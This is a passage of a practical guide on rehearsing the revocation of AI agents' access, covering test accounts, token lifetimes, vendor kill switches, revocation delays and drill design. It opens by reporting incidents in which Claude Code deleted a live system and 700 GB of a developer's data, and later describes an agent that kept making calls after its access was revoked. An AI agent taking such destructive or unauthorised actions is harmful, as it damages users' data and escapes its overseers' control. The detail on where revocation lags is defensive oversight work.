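- Fortune (2026) reports that a set-up mistake on the engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop confused the automation about what was real and what was safe to delete. Claude Code, which Grigorev was using to update a website, then destroyed the live system instead of some duplicates.
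- In the case told in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the harmful step was itself a safety test. Claude was checking a script meant to delete temporary files, and the check deleted 700 GB of the developer Sebastien Guillemot's own data, including a week's work.

Guillemot's case most closely resembles a recovery rehearsal. A deletion test needs at least as much isolation as the deletion itself, even if the test is meant to make deletion safer.

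### Setting up the account and deleting it afterwards

The tester should complete these steps before connecting the agent, apart from the last:

1. **Create separate credentials.** The test needs its own user, its own keys and its own app registration, which is the service's record of the application that is connecting. Opening a sandbox on screen is not enough. With Stripe, for instance, the key in the integration's code determines whether a request goes to the sandbox or to live mode, whatever the dashboard shows. The tester should use the test credential to request one harmless live record and confirm that the service refuses. The agent should run on a machine or user profile that holds no production credentials.
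2. **Enter invented data with known values.** If customer 0417 has a phone number ending in 0417, a tester can spot a wrong value at a glance. The data should include awkward cases, such as an empty field, a name with accents and two customers with the same name.
3. **Use only recipients the tester controls.** This applies to phone numbers and calendar invitations as well as email addresses. The tester should send one message and check where it arrives before letting the agent send any.
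4. **Remove shared folders and inherited permissions.** A new folder often takes over the sharing settings of the folder above it, and a new user may join company-wide groups automatically. Microsoft advises against casual sharing of content between a sandbox and production.
5. **Set a spending limit.** Tests can cost money even if no payment is involved. Salesforce's *Get Started with Testing API* warns that its agent tests use up credits and can modify data.
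6. **Record the starting state.** This means exporting the data, permissions, rules and settings, with a count of the records and the time of the export. To check a record later, the tester should fetch it by its identifier. Stripe cautions that its search results can lag behind recent changes, and that somebody who repeats a request because the new object seems to be missing may create a duplicate.
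7. **Delete the account at the end.** The tester first saves the results somewhere else, then revokes the credentials, removes any automations the test created, and deletes the data and the account.

Testers should also check how deletion works for each account. Stripe's automatic clean-up can't be undone and leaves behind "meters", a type of billing object that users have to delete by hand. Stripe's older test mode can't be deleted at all. Each account should also have a named owner and an end date, because people forget test accounts. Microsoft warns that an attacker who gets into a non-production tenant may learn useful things about production.

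### What must match production

The main weakness of a test account is that it may differ from production in ways that change the result. A recovery that works on a trial plan with 20 records might not work on the firm's actual plan with 12,000. Before testing, the tester should compare at least the following:

| What to compare | How a difference could mislead |
|---|---|
| Licence or plan | The test account has a restore function that the live plan lacks |
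| Retention periods | A deleted file stays recoverable for longer in the test account |
| Token lifetimes and sign-in rules | Access ends sooner in the test than it would in production |
| Consent settings | The agent can gain a permission in production that the test tenant would block |
| The user's role | An administrator restores something that a support employee could not |
| Data volume | A restoration that takes a minute in the test takes hours in production |
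| Automations and linked systems | A change stays in one place in the test but spreads in production |
| Interface and tool version | The tester uses the dashboard and the agent uses the API |
| Date of the copy | Somebody has changed a production setting since the vendor or tester copied it |

Some of these settings are easy to copy. Microsoft recommends recreating production's sign-in rules, consent settings and token lifetimes in the test tenant so that an app doesn't fail unexpectedly after launch. These settings also affect how an agent gains access and how long it keeps it.

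An exact copy may still be impossible. Only one Entra tenant can own a given domain name, so the accounting firm PwC tells its application owners that their non-production tenants can't be identical to the production one. Email addresses and usernames have to differ, which matters if a rule treats addresses at the firm's own domain as internal.

Copies also go out of date. A Salesforce sandbox is a snapshot that doesn't update when the live system changes. Developer sandboxes copy the configuration but no customer data, and can be refreshed once a day. Full sandboxes also copy all or most of the data, but can be refreshed only once every 29 days. They are the most realistic option, but also the most sensitive because the agent can read real customers' details. Refreshing a sandbox destroys whatever the tester has added, including evidence from an unfinished test.

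Copying only the configuration can leave gaps too. Salesforce gives the example of its add-on for non-profit organisations, which stores some settings as data. A Developer sandbox may therefore contain a setting that names a default account but not the account itself. An automation that depends on that account could fail in the sandbox but work in production, or the tester could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

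### Which results carry over

Test results about what a credential permits usually apply to production if production uses the same type of credential, with the same permissions and on the same plan. If a test credential allows a deletion, the organisation should assume the live equivalent does too. A refusal in the test is a less reliable guide to production, because it may come from a sandbox restriction that production lacks.

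Results about restoring a single item carry over to the live service if the licence, retention period, role and interface match. Timings are less reliable. Suppose the invented firm restores 50 test records in one minute. At that rate, 12,000 records would take four hours, but the service may slow down large batches or refuse them. The firm can check by repeating the test with 500 and then 5,000 records. If the time grows roughly in proportion, the four-hour estimate is reasonable. Timings from the firm's later revocation tests on these accounts may also differ from those on the live service, because a sandbox may enforce a revocation at a different speed.

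A sandbox test that shows no side effects is weak evidence that production will have none. Oracle's *Features Available for Limited Testing in Sandbox Accounts* notes that a NetSuite sandbox takes no action on direct deposits and sends no payment through several alternative payment methods. Undoing such a payment in the sandbox would teach a tester nothing about recovering real money. Stripe simulates failed payouts and disputed charges, which lets a firm practise its response, but no real customer or bank makes any decisions. For effects that a sandbox can't reproduce, the organisation needs the provider's terms and a plan for compensation.

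The invented firm could test bulk changes to customer records in the database vendor's sandbox, filled with 12,000 invented customers and with outside email switched off. For the mailbox and shared drive, it would create a disposable user in its live tenant, because the real token policy and retention periods matter for those tests. That user would have a new folder with no inherited sharing, and a mail rule would block mail to every address except two that the firm owns. This arrangement is acceptable only if the agent acts on behalf of that one user. If the agent needs permission over the whole tenant, the firm should use a separate tenant.

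Finally, the firm would add one invented customer to the live database, with an email address and phone number that belong to nobody else. A person, not the agent, would change the phone number through the agent's interface and then try to restore it, using a temporary credential limited to that record. If the database can't limit a credential to one record, the firm should have the person use the ordinary interface instead. That would still show whether a live automation copies the change elsewhere, but not whether the agent's interface can reverse it.

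## Cutting off access: the controls and their delays

An organisation can cut off an AI agent in six main ways. It can halt the agent, disconnect it in the AI product, revoke its grant at the service, revoke its refresh tokens, disable its identity, or replace the keys it shares with other software. Most of these controls leave some access working for minutes or hours. Testers need to know the documented delays before trying the controls on a test account, because otherwise they can't tell a slow revocation from a failed one.

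### Halting the agent and disconnecting it

Halting the agent ends the program that chooses its actions. It is usually the quickest control and the best to try first, because an agent that has merely misunderstood its task will make no new requests once its program ends. But some products don't allow it. *Authenticate Application Id* (2026), from Entra Diff, a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, notes that nobody can stop or pause a run of Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent once it starts, although a run may take only a few minutes. Halting also leaves every credential valid, so a second session or a scheduled restart can continue with the same access.

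Disconnecting the agent in the settings of the product that runs it, such as ChatGPT or Claude, may only delete that product's copy of the token. To make the service reject any other copies, the product has to ask the service's authorization server to revoke the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard for these requests, designed partly for users who log out of an application or uninstall it.

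To check whether a particular product revokes an agent's grant when the agent is disconnected, a tester can disconnect it and then open the service's own list of connected applications. If the agent is still listed, the grant is still in place and somebody has to revoke it at the service.

### Revoking the grant and its refresh tokens

Revoking the grant or its refresh tokens is meant to stop the agent from renewing its access. Under RFC 7009, the revocation of a token runs like this:

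1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, along with its own credentials.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to that client.
3. The server invalidates the token. Depending on its policy, it may also invalidate related tokens and the grant itself.
4. The server replies with the code 200.

"OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation" (Lodderstedt et al.) requires servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If the client sends the refresh token for revocation, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those issued under the same grant. If the client sends only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can immediately use it to get a new access token.

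The 200 reply does not prove that a token was revoked. A server also sends it when the submitted token is invalid, because an invalid token needs no revoking. If a script submits a truncated copy of a token, it will get a 200 reply while the real token keeps working. Even after a successful revocation, some of the provider's servers may apply the change later than others.

RFC 7009 does little to help an administrator stop somebody else's agent, because the revocation request has to come from the client that received the token. The administrator needs a separate control in the service, such as a page that lists users' connections.

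### Why an access token can survive revocation

Many services use self-contained access tokens. Each token contains its account, the service it is for, its permissions and its expiry time. The issuer adds a digital signature that only it can produce but anyone can verify with its public key. When the agent presents the token, the service checks the signature, expiry time and permissions without contacting the issuer. If an administrator disables the account at 10:05, the token still passes these checks, so one that expires at 11:00 can work until then.

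The main alternative is a reference token, a random string that carries no information of its own. The service has to check it with the authorization server each time the agent presents it, so a revocation can take effect at the next request. This adds an exchange to every request. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, by the German security firm ERNW, reports that Microsoft considers this overhead too high for Entra. Entra also lacks the revocation address that RFC 7009 describes. Adding one would not solve the problem, because a revocation request would reach only the authorization server, and services that check tokens locally would keep accepting the revoked token.

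In an example from ERNW, an administrator disables a compromised account and revokes its refresh tokens, but an access token already issued can keep working for up to 90 minutes. Earlier research by Fabian Bader found that disabling or deleting an account sometimes invalidated ordinary access tokens too, so the delay can be shorter.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but make clients renew their tokens more often. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rules out longer lifetimes and keeps the default of about an hour for all applications because, if someone stole an eight-hour token, staff could not end that session until the token expired.

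### Signalling a revocation to other services

Another approach keeps self-contained tokens but lets systems notify each other when access should end. In *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes letting a security tool or a company's login system send any authorization server a request that names a user. The server would have to revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, though Parecki accepts that this may not be technically feasible.

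The server's success reply, code 204, means that revocation has begun, but some tokens may still work when the reply arrives. The caller can receive a separate "session revoked" message when revocation finishes if both systems support the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for exchanging security events. The revocation proposal was still a draft in February 2026, and that version was due to expire on 29 August, so a buyer should ask whether a provider supports it. If the agent acts through an employee's account, the request also logs the employee out on every device.

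Microsoft already uses event signals in a system called continuous access evaluation. Entra notifies participating services of certain events, and those services then reject tokens that have not yet expired. Microsoft lists five events for user accounts:

- somebody deletes or disables the account;
- somebody changes or resets its password;
- somebody turns on multifactor authentication for it;
- an administrator revokes all its refresh tokens;
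- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high-risk.

Withdrawing consent from a single application is not on this list, so an administrator who removes only the agent's grant should assume that the agent's current access token will work until it expires.

Microsoft's figures apply under different conditions:

| Time | What it measures | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 minutes | Default life of an access token | Sessions without continuous access evaluation |
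| Up to 28 hours | Life of an access token | Sessions with continuous access evaluation |
| Up to 15 minutes | Delay before a service acts on an event | The five user events above |
| Up to a day | Delay before a change to a sign-in policy or group takes effect | Some policy updates take up to two hours instead |
| About 15 minutes | Delay before SharePoint Online and Teams recognise a re-enabled account | Somebody re-enables the account soon after disabling it |
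| 35 to 40 minutes | The same delay in Exchange Online | Somebody re-enables the account soon after disabling it |

Microsoft's page on access tokens says that each token gets a random default lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, 75 on average. Microsoft often gives the default as one hour elsewhere, but 90 minutes is the safer number for planning.

Microsoft argues that a token lifetime as long as 28 hours is harmless if events can cut it short, but that holds only when the right event occurs and the service receives it. ERNW requested tokens for Microsoft's own services and could inspect those for 740 services. Tokens for only 33 of these services carried the marker for continuous access evaluation, and only 7 of the 33 had the longer lifetime. Coverage is better for many firms than these counts suggest, because the 33 include Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, where most office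 work happens. Microsoft has also added services recently. Wong (2025), in *Real-Time Security with Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) comes to Azure DevOps*, announced support in Microsoft's code-hosting service, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* reports that Power Platform followed in August 2026.

Two gaps matter more for AI agents. First, the client has to request this kind of token. If an agent's developer leaves out the request, the agent gets an ordinary token, even when the service supports the system. ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often didn't make the request. Second, other companies have no public way to connect their services to Microsoft's event system. If the invented firm keeps its mail and files in Microsoft 365 and its customer records with another vendor, disabling an account in Entra might stop the agent's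 mail access within minutes but leave its database token working until it expires.

Microsoft says guest accounts don't receive this protection either, so testers who use a guest account in a separate test tenant could measure a much slower cut-off than they would see in production.

### Disabling an agent's identity

Most of the figures above describe people's accounts. Microsoft also offers agent identities, which are Entra accounts made for AI agents. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* describes three ways an agent can obtain access, and which one it uses affects how to stop it.

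An agent that acts on behalf of an employee receives tokens in the employee's name, so the five user events should apply. That makes revoking the employee's sessions the quickest documented way to cut off the agent, but the employee has to log in again too. Deleting the agent's application may be less effective. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a May 2024 experiment that deleted the Entra record of an application using a signed-in user's token. The token kept working. Microsoft may have changed this since, but a tester should still check both controls.

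An agent can also have its own user account, with a mailbox and calendar. Disabling that account doesn't interrupt anyone else. Microsoft describes it as similar to any other user account, which suggests that the five events apply to it, though Microsoft doesn't say so explicitly in the documentation.

It is less clear how quickly access ends for an agent that connects as itself. Disabling its identity prevents it from obtaining new tokens. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes faster enforcement for software accounts when an administrator disables or deletes one, or when Microsoft rates it as high-risk. But this applies only to requests that an organisation's own business applications make to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, and the document doesn't mention agent identities. A June 2026 version of the agent documentation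 adds only that "some resources" support continuous access evaluation. Until a test shows otherwise, the organisation should assume that an agent's existing tokens last until they expire.

How long that takes is also uncertain. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports an agent token with a lifetime of 599 seconds, about ten minutes. A sample agent token in Microsoft's documentation lasts just over eight hours. The first is a single observation and the second may be only an illustration, so the tester should check the issue and expiry times in the organisation's own tokens. Many tokens are easy to decode, and the marker "xms_cc" with the value "cp1" shows whether continuous access evaluation covers them. Decoding a token on the tester's own computer is safer than pasting a live credential into a website.

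ERNW confirmed that for people's accounts, a sign-in frequency policy, which sets how often users must sign in, brings token lifetimes back from 28 hours to 60 to 90 minutes. In March 2026, however, Microsoft listed sign-in frequency, location rules and session controls among the policies that do not apply to agent identities. The only available access control was to block the agent entirely.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes three blocking policies, for agents that connect as themselves, agents with user accounts, and people signing in to agents. Stopping all agent activity requires all three. The instructions create each policy in "report-only" mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it. An administrator who first follows these steps during an emergency could finish them with every agent still running. It is better to create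 the policies in advance and practise switching them on.

Microsoft warns that disabling agent identities may also cause some of its products to fall back to ordinary application accounts, which lack the tracking and controls for agents. The tester should check the sign-in logs for a new account doing the old agent's work.

### How four other vendors handle revocation

Documentation from four other companies uses "revoke" for different kinds of access. Okta sells login and permission management, including a "kill switch" for AI agents. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* covers outside AI programs that use the company's search tools. Notion's *Revoke an MCP client connection* covers those that use a shared workspace, and Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* (2026) covers those that reach company data through a gateway.

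| Vendor and control | What it withdraws | Access tokens already issued | Reconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta: disable the agent record, linked application and authorization server | The agent's ability to get new tokens | Valid until expiry unless an administrator revokes them | No new tokens while all three are disabled |
| Elastic: revoke a connection | One user's session with one client | Access ends immediately | The user can authorise the client again |
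| Elastic: revoke a client | Every user's connection through that client | Stop working at the next validation | Users need a different client |
| Notion: revoke a client connection | One member's active tokens for one client | Revoked | The member can reconnect if workspace policy allows it |
| Redpanda: revoke a client's tokens | Every user's refresh tokens for that client | May work until expiry, typically minutes | Users can sign in again |

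Okta's kill switch is entirely manual. Suspicious behaviour does not trigger it, so Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. Disabling the agent record is only one of the three steps needed to cut off access. Tokens from Okta's built-in authorization server can remain valid for up to 60 minutes, a lifetime that Okta fixes. Customers can set a different lifetime on a custom server.

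Firms can easily overlook the risk that an employee will reconnect an agent after its access is revoked. If the invented firm revokes a support employee's connection at Notion, the employee may see an error, assume it is a glitch and click "connect" again, restoring the agent's access within a minute. The firm therefore also has to block the client in its workspace policy, or at least tell the employee what has happened. Notion also lets organisations with centrally managed connections deny a member access altogether, but this affects all the member's centrally managed AI clients.

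Elastic warns that removing someone from the company directory does not revoke their existing connections, so an agent could keep using a former employee's access.

The replies to these commands are useful evidence if the tester reads them carefully. Notion returns the number of tokens it revoked, so a count of two when the tester expected one may mean there was a forgotten session. But Notion gives the same "not found" reply for a connection that doesn't exist and for one outside the organisation, so that reply doesn't prove the agent has lost access. Redpanda returns zero if an administrator runs its command a second time.

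### Replacing shared keys

Some agents use an API key, a fixed credential that a service accepts from any program presenting it and that may never expire. Microsoft notes that an agent with an API key bypasses Entra's sign-in policies, so disabling its Entra identity won't affect that access. The PocketOS agent used this kind of credential. The remedy is to delete the key at the service that issued it and give a new key to any program that still needs one.

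Deleting a shared key breaks every program that uses it. If the invented firm's agent shares a database key with the website's contact form and a nightly backup, deleting the key cuts off all three. In routine maintenance, the firm would create a new key, move the form and the backup to it, and only then delete the old one. In an emergency, it has to delete the old key first and accept the interruption. People may also hesitate for fear of breaking something they don't know about, while the agent keeps running. Giving the agent its own key avoids the problem. Where that isn't possible, the firm should list every program that uses the shared key and include them in the rehearsal.

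Microsoft's agent identities share credentials in a less obvious way. Each identity belongs to a "blueprint", a template that can serve many agents. Only the blueprint holds the credentials, so replacing them affects every agent under it.

Disabling one identity may also not be enough. Compass Security found that a program with the blueprint's credentials could always create new agent identities, which might inherit permissions an administrator had approved for the blueprint. If someone may have stolen those credentials, or the agent can read them, the administrator should disable the whole blueprint. Keeping unrelated agents under separate blueprints can limit the disruption.

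### How many changes can follow the order to stop

These delays set a limit on the damage an agent can do after someone decides to stop it. With *r* again the number of changes per minute, let *a* be the minutes from the order to stop until somebody completes the revocation, and *s* the longest time that any of the agent's existing access survives afterwards. The number of further changes is then at most

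*r* × (*a* + *s*),

apart from work in flight. If the invented firm revokes access at once and the agent has a token with 60 minutes left, the limit is 30 × 60, or 1,800 changes. If the employee on duty first spends ten minutes looking for the right page, it rises to 2,100. The earlier estimate of 900 changes assumed that the service would stop accepting requests after ten minutes. Until a test confirms such a figure, the firm should use the longest documented one.

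The differences between the documented lifetimes are large:

| Longest surviving access | Where the figure comes from | Maximum changes at 30 a minute, with no delay in acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Compass Security's agent token | 300 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's delay for user events | 450 |
| 60 minutes | Okta's built-in authorization server | 1,800 |
| 90 minutes | Microsoft's longest default token | 2,700 |
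| 8 hours 5 minutes | Microsoft's sample agent token | 14,550 |
| 28 hours | Microsoft's longest token, if no event ends it early | 50,400 |

With either of the last two, the agent would have time to change all 12,000 of the firm's customer records. These are worst cases, because a token will often be partway through its life when the administrator acts, and halting the agent, if that works, should end its requests much sooner. The calculation applies when halting fails or another program has the token.

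The limit also depends on conditions that the firm has to check. If the agent can still renew its access with a refresh token or use a forgotten API key, *s* has no upper limit. The rate must also be a true maximum. A setting of 30 changes a minute in the agent product may apply to each session separately, so two sessions could make 60, and the setting would not restrict a stolen token used elsewhere. A rate limit at the service is more dependable.

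South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires. An agent whose credential allows 200 changes can't make more than that, even if revocation is late. This would suit the invented firm, which could issue a new allowance each morning, but only if its service supports such limits. South also considers prompt revocation largely unsolved when agents pass their authority on to other agents, which makes a fixed allowance more valuable in those cases.

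### Who can stop the agent and who can restart it

The time *a* often depends on who has permission to revoke access. If only one administrator can do it and that person is on a flight, even the fastest documented control is no help. The organisation should let several people stop the agent, including somebody on duty whenever it runs. Restarting it can require more authority, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes some working time, while a premature restart could repeat the original damage.

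Microsoft's roles for agent identities now follow this pattern. A "sponsor" is accountable for an agent's purpose, and an "owner" handles its technical administration. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* records a documentation change under which sponsors can disable an agent identity but cannot re-enable or restore it. Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) adds that an owner or administrator has to re-enable or restore it. The invented firm could make its support lead the sponsor and its IT administrator the owner. It would also need a second owner, or a mistaken stop on a Friday evening could last until Monday.

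You can't reliably tell from a job title who has these permissions. Compass Security tested several roles and found that the Application Administrator role, which manages ordinary applications in Entra, could not control agent identities. In Elastic's cloud console, users can revoke connections they created, but the equivalent page in its Kibana interface requires a security privilege. Someone with read-only access there can see the agent's connection but can't end it. Each person on the firm's list should log in with their normal account and stop the test agent once, without help from the administrator.

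In an emergency, disabling an agent is usually better than deleting it. Microsoft keeps a disabled agent identity in place, whereas deleting a blueprint triggers a clean-up of all its agents, which may run hours or days later. An administrator can restore the blueprint within 30 days, but if the clean-up has already run, they must also restore each agent individually. Deletion makes more sense once the organisation has finished investigating and wants to retire the agent for good. South warns that an agent whose credentials are gone may still have a registration and trust relationships that someone could exploit later.

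Restoring access takes time too. After a firm re-enables an account, the account's mailbox may take 40 minutes to work again, and somebody who doesn't expect this could start changing settings that were already correct. At Elastic, restoring a revoked client means creating a new one and sending the new credentials to every user. The written instructions should give the expected wait for each service and name the person who can approve the restart.

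## Rehearsing revocation: measuring when the agent's effects really stop

An organisation can use the documented delays to estimate how long an agent's access might outlast a revocation, but it still has to measure this with its own settings, credentials and staff. In the basic test, an agent makes harmless changes in a test account, someone orders a stop, and the tester finds the last change that took effect. The hard part is knowing when to stop checking, because a service may refuse one request and accept the next, and tasks the agent set up earlier may run long after its own access has ended.

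### Running the test

The tester needs two streams of requests, one from the agent doing its ordinary work and one from a short script that keeps presenting the agent's access token, whatever reply it gets. Without the script, the tester couldn't tell an agent that has lost its access from one that has finished its task or given up. If the agent product hides the token, the tester can connect a small program with the same type of grant and the same permissions, and the operator can revoke access for both. The script's copy of the token is a live credential and needs as much protection as the original. In September, the US standards agency NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens.

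The test then runs like this:

1. **Start with something harmless.** The tester reads one invented record, makes ten writes and checks that all ten appear in the service's records. If they don't, a later absence of writes will prove nothing.
2. **Number every write.** The agent and the script each add notes with serial numbers, such as "agent-0001" and "script-0001". Separate notes are better than a single field, where each number would overwrite the one before.
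3. **Run a control.** A second credential, which nobody will revoke, makes similar writes. If both credentials fail at the same moment, the service is probably down.
4. **Give the order without warning the operator.** The person on duty receives a message such as "The agent is entering wrong phone numbers. Stop it." Staff should know that drills happen, but not when. The tester gives the order soon after the agent has obtained a fresh access token, because a token that expires during the test can look like a successful revocation.
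5. **Time each action,** from the order to the last change.
6. **Keep sending after the first refusal.** The script continues until it has met nothing but refusals for a period chosen in advance.
7. **Try to get back in.** The script uses the refresh token to ask for a new access token. The tester also opens a new agent session, clicks "connect" as an employee might, and tries the other credentials in the inventory.
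8. **Find the last write in the service's own records.** The tester does this from a separate account. The replies to the script are not enough, because a request can time out and still change a record, and a service can accept a job that it carries out later.
9. **Look again later,** after an hour and the next morning, for scheduled work.
10. **Reconnect the agent and watch** for anything that resumes.

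Halting the agent ends its own writes, so the script has to run on a different machine or under a different user. Otherwise the writes will stop even if revocation failed.

The tester should record six times:

| Moment | What marks it |
|---|---|
| Order | The operator receives the message |
| Action begins | The operator opens the right control |
| Revocation | The service confirms the operator's action |
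| First refusal | The service rejects a numbered write |
| Last acceptance | The service accepts a numbered write for the last time |
| Last effect | The latest change appears in the service's records |

The revocation window runs from the moment access is revoked to the last time the service accepts a request from the agent. The agent's last effect can come later if work it had already started is still running. The tester should compare the service's timestamps with the clock used for the drill, because if the agent makes 30 changes a minute, a one-minute error shifts the result by 30 changes.

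The operator should work from the same written instructions that staff would use in an emergency. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, recommends a tested revocation playbook for every identity an AI system creates, covering who acts, how, and how they validate the result. Saul, who leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, also warns that killing an agent can corrupt data in systems that depend on it. The tester should therefore note anything else that breaks during the drill, such as a report that stops updating or a half-finished batch of records.

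### Aikido's test of deleted Google keys

An experiment from May 2026 is a good model for this measurement. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials that the security company Aikido ran over two days. In each trial, the team created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with the deleted key until no request had succeeded for several minutes. They sent requests this often to reach as many of Google's servers as possible, because they couldn't control which server handled each request.

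The deleted keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google had told users in its deletion message that a deleted key could no longer make requests. Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

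The delay between deleting a credential and its ceasing to work depended heavily on the type of credential. Google service account keys, which programs use to log in as themselves, stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion, while a newer type of key for Google's Gemini models took about a minute. The older API keys had the same long delay whether they gave access to Gemini, maps or a data warehouse. An organisation that tested a service account key and then gave its agent an API key would therefore underestimate how long the agent could keep acting after the key was deleted.

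Success rates also varied with where the requests came from. In five further trials, the team sent requests from rented machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and south-east Asia at the same time. In one trial, the success rates during the first minute were 82%, 60% and 32% respectively. Leon could not explain the pattern from outside Google. The variation is a reason to send some test requests from wherever the agent runs, because many agent products run in the vendor's data centre, and requests from an office laptop may reach different servers.

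Repeated trials are necessary because a single trial could have given a window of either 8 minutes or 23. Even ten trials do not establish a maximum. If the trials are comparable, the chance that the next window will be the longest yet is 1 in *n* + 1 after *n* trials, which is 25% after three and 9% after ten. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deleted key to stop working, which leaves a margin above the longest result.

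Google's usage graph also grouped rejected requests from every deleted key under the label "apikey:UNKNOWN", so requests from an old program still using a forgotten key would look the same as the agent's. Serial numbers identify the agent's successful writes, but the tester needs the script's own log to identify the refused ones.

### How many refusals are enough

In the trial with 5% success, a tester who sent a single request one minute after deletion would almost certainly have received a refusal. They might have recorded a revocation window of less than a minute, although the key kept working for nearly seven more minutes, if not longer.

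The number of refusals needed follows from a short calculation. If the service still accepts a share *p* of requests, and each request has the same independent chance, the probability that *n* requests in a row all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the service still accepts a fraction *p* = 0.05 of requests, the chance that it refuses all *n* = 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Sixty refusals in a row are therefore fairly good evidence that the service now accepts fewer than 5% of requests, but poor evidence that it accepts none.

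| Share still accepted | Chance that one probe fails | Chance that 60 probes all fail | Probes needed to bring that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Under 0.001% | 21 |
| 5% | 95% | 4.6% | 90 |
| 1% | 99% | 55% | 459 |

At four requests a second, 459 probes take just under two minutes, so the test needs a script rather than a person clicking "refresh". Even a small share of requests that still succeed matters, because an agent may retry after a refusal. With a 5% success rate, it would need 20 attempts on average to make one change, which takes a program a few seconds.

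The calculation fails if the requests are not independent. A program that keeps one network connection open may reach the same server every time, in which case 60 refusals amount to little more than one observation. The script should open a new connection for each request and, if possible, send from more than one place. It should also spread its requests over time, because a server that has just restarted could load an old list of valid credentials. A burst of 459 probes in two minutes would miss this if it happened later. The tester can send rapid requests until several minutes pass without a success, then one every few seconds until the longest documented token lifetime has passed. They should first check that both rates are within the provider's limits, or the service may refuse requests because there are too many of them.

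### Six stages between revoking access and preventing changes

An agent can continue to make changes after a service truthfully reports a revocation, because several systems may have to act before the changes stop. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this process into six stages for agents that reach their tools through gateways, programs that check whether an agent may make a call before passing it on. Gateways often keep a local copy of the agent's permissions, and each gateway must receive notice when those permissions end.

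| Stage | What has happened | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0: committed | The login server has recorded the revocation | No other system knows |
| C1: queued | The server has stored a notice to send | The notice has not left |
| C2: acknowledged | A receiving system has confirmed that the notice arrived | It may lose the notice |
| C3: stored | The receiving system has checked and saved the notice | The gateways may not have it |
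| C4: enforced | Every gateway has installed the block and returned a receipt | A change may still get through |
| C5: effects prevented | No protected change has got through any gateway during a stated period | Later calls and unknown gateways remain untested |

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if the login server has recorded it, every gateway enforces it, and separate evidence from the tools confirms that no changes got through. C1 to C3 show only progress towards complete revocation.

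They tested the distinction on 16 cloud machines. Eight were gateways, four for each of two receiving systems, A and B. A file store and a database sat behind the gateways. In each round, the researchers logged out a real session on the login server, waited for the notice to spread, and then sent 225 calls that would each create a file or a database row. To imitate a fault, they blocked only the network path from receiver B to its gateways. B still received, acknowledged and stored the notice.

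With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. With the fault, 112 calls went through and all of them took effect. After the researchers removed the fault and B's gateways returned their receipts, the gateways again refused every call. The counts were the same in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 on a separate set of 16 machines. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 of the 225 calls to B's gateways, so the 49.78% that went through reflects the design and does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice. The experiment establishes that a login server's records can show successful delivery while half the gateways are still letting an agent make changes.

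Such a fault would not necessarily repair itself. In a related test, the login server marked an acknowledged notice as delivered and no longer had it queued for sending. A second delivery route worked for other notices but did not recover that one. An operator who sees "delivered" could therefore wait indefinitely for the system to catch up.

If every probe had gone through one of A's gateways, all of them would have been refused and the tester would have missed the fault. Tests therefore have to cover each service and each route the agent uses. The invented firm needs separate results for its mailbox, customer database and shared drive, even if one button is supposed to revoke access to all three.

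Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with a live agent, using the older model GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks. They revoked the agent's access after its first tool call and let it continue. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of 20 runs, and none succeeded. When the revocation notice was stored but not enforced, the agent made 344 more calls across 18 of 20 runs. The gateways allowed all of these calls, which caused 145 changes.

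Counting allowed calls would have overstated the damage in that experiment, since many calls only read data or changed nothing. In two of the 20 runs with the fault, the agent made no more calls even though its access still worked, so a tester who watched the agent instead of using a script might have recorded both as successful revocations.

An outside customer can rarely see C1 to C4, which happen inside the provider's systems, but it can see the confirmation at C0 and look for changes at C5. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence from after C3 is indispensable. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway installs the block in the first, while one gateway fails to install it in the second and lets a change through. Any rule that uses only those records must give the same answer for both, so it can't reliably tell which revocation worked.

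The drill's record should keep earlier failures even if every system reports success by the end. If a gateway takes 12 minutes to install the block, the record should include the changes the agent made during that time.

### Work in flight

Unfinished work can sit in a queue, wait on a schedule or a webhook, or belong to another agent with its own credential. Cancelling it may not help, because Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that cancelled or timed-out tasks can still take effect.

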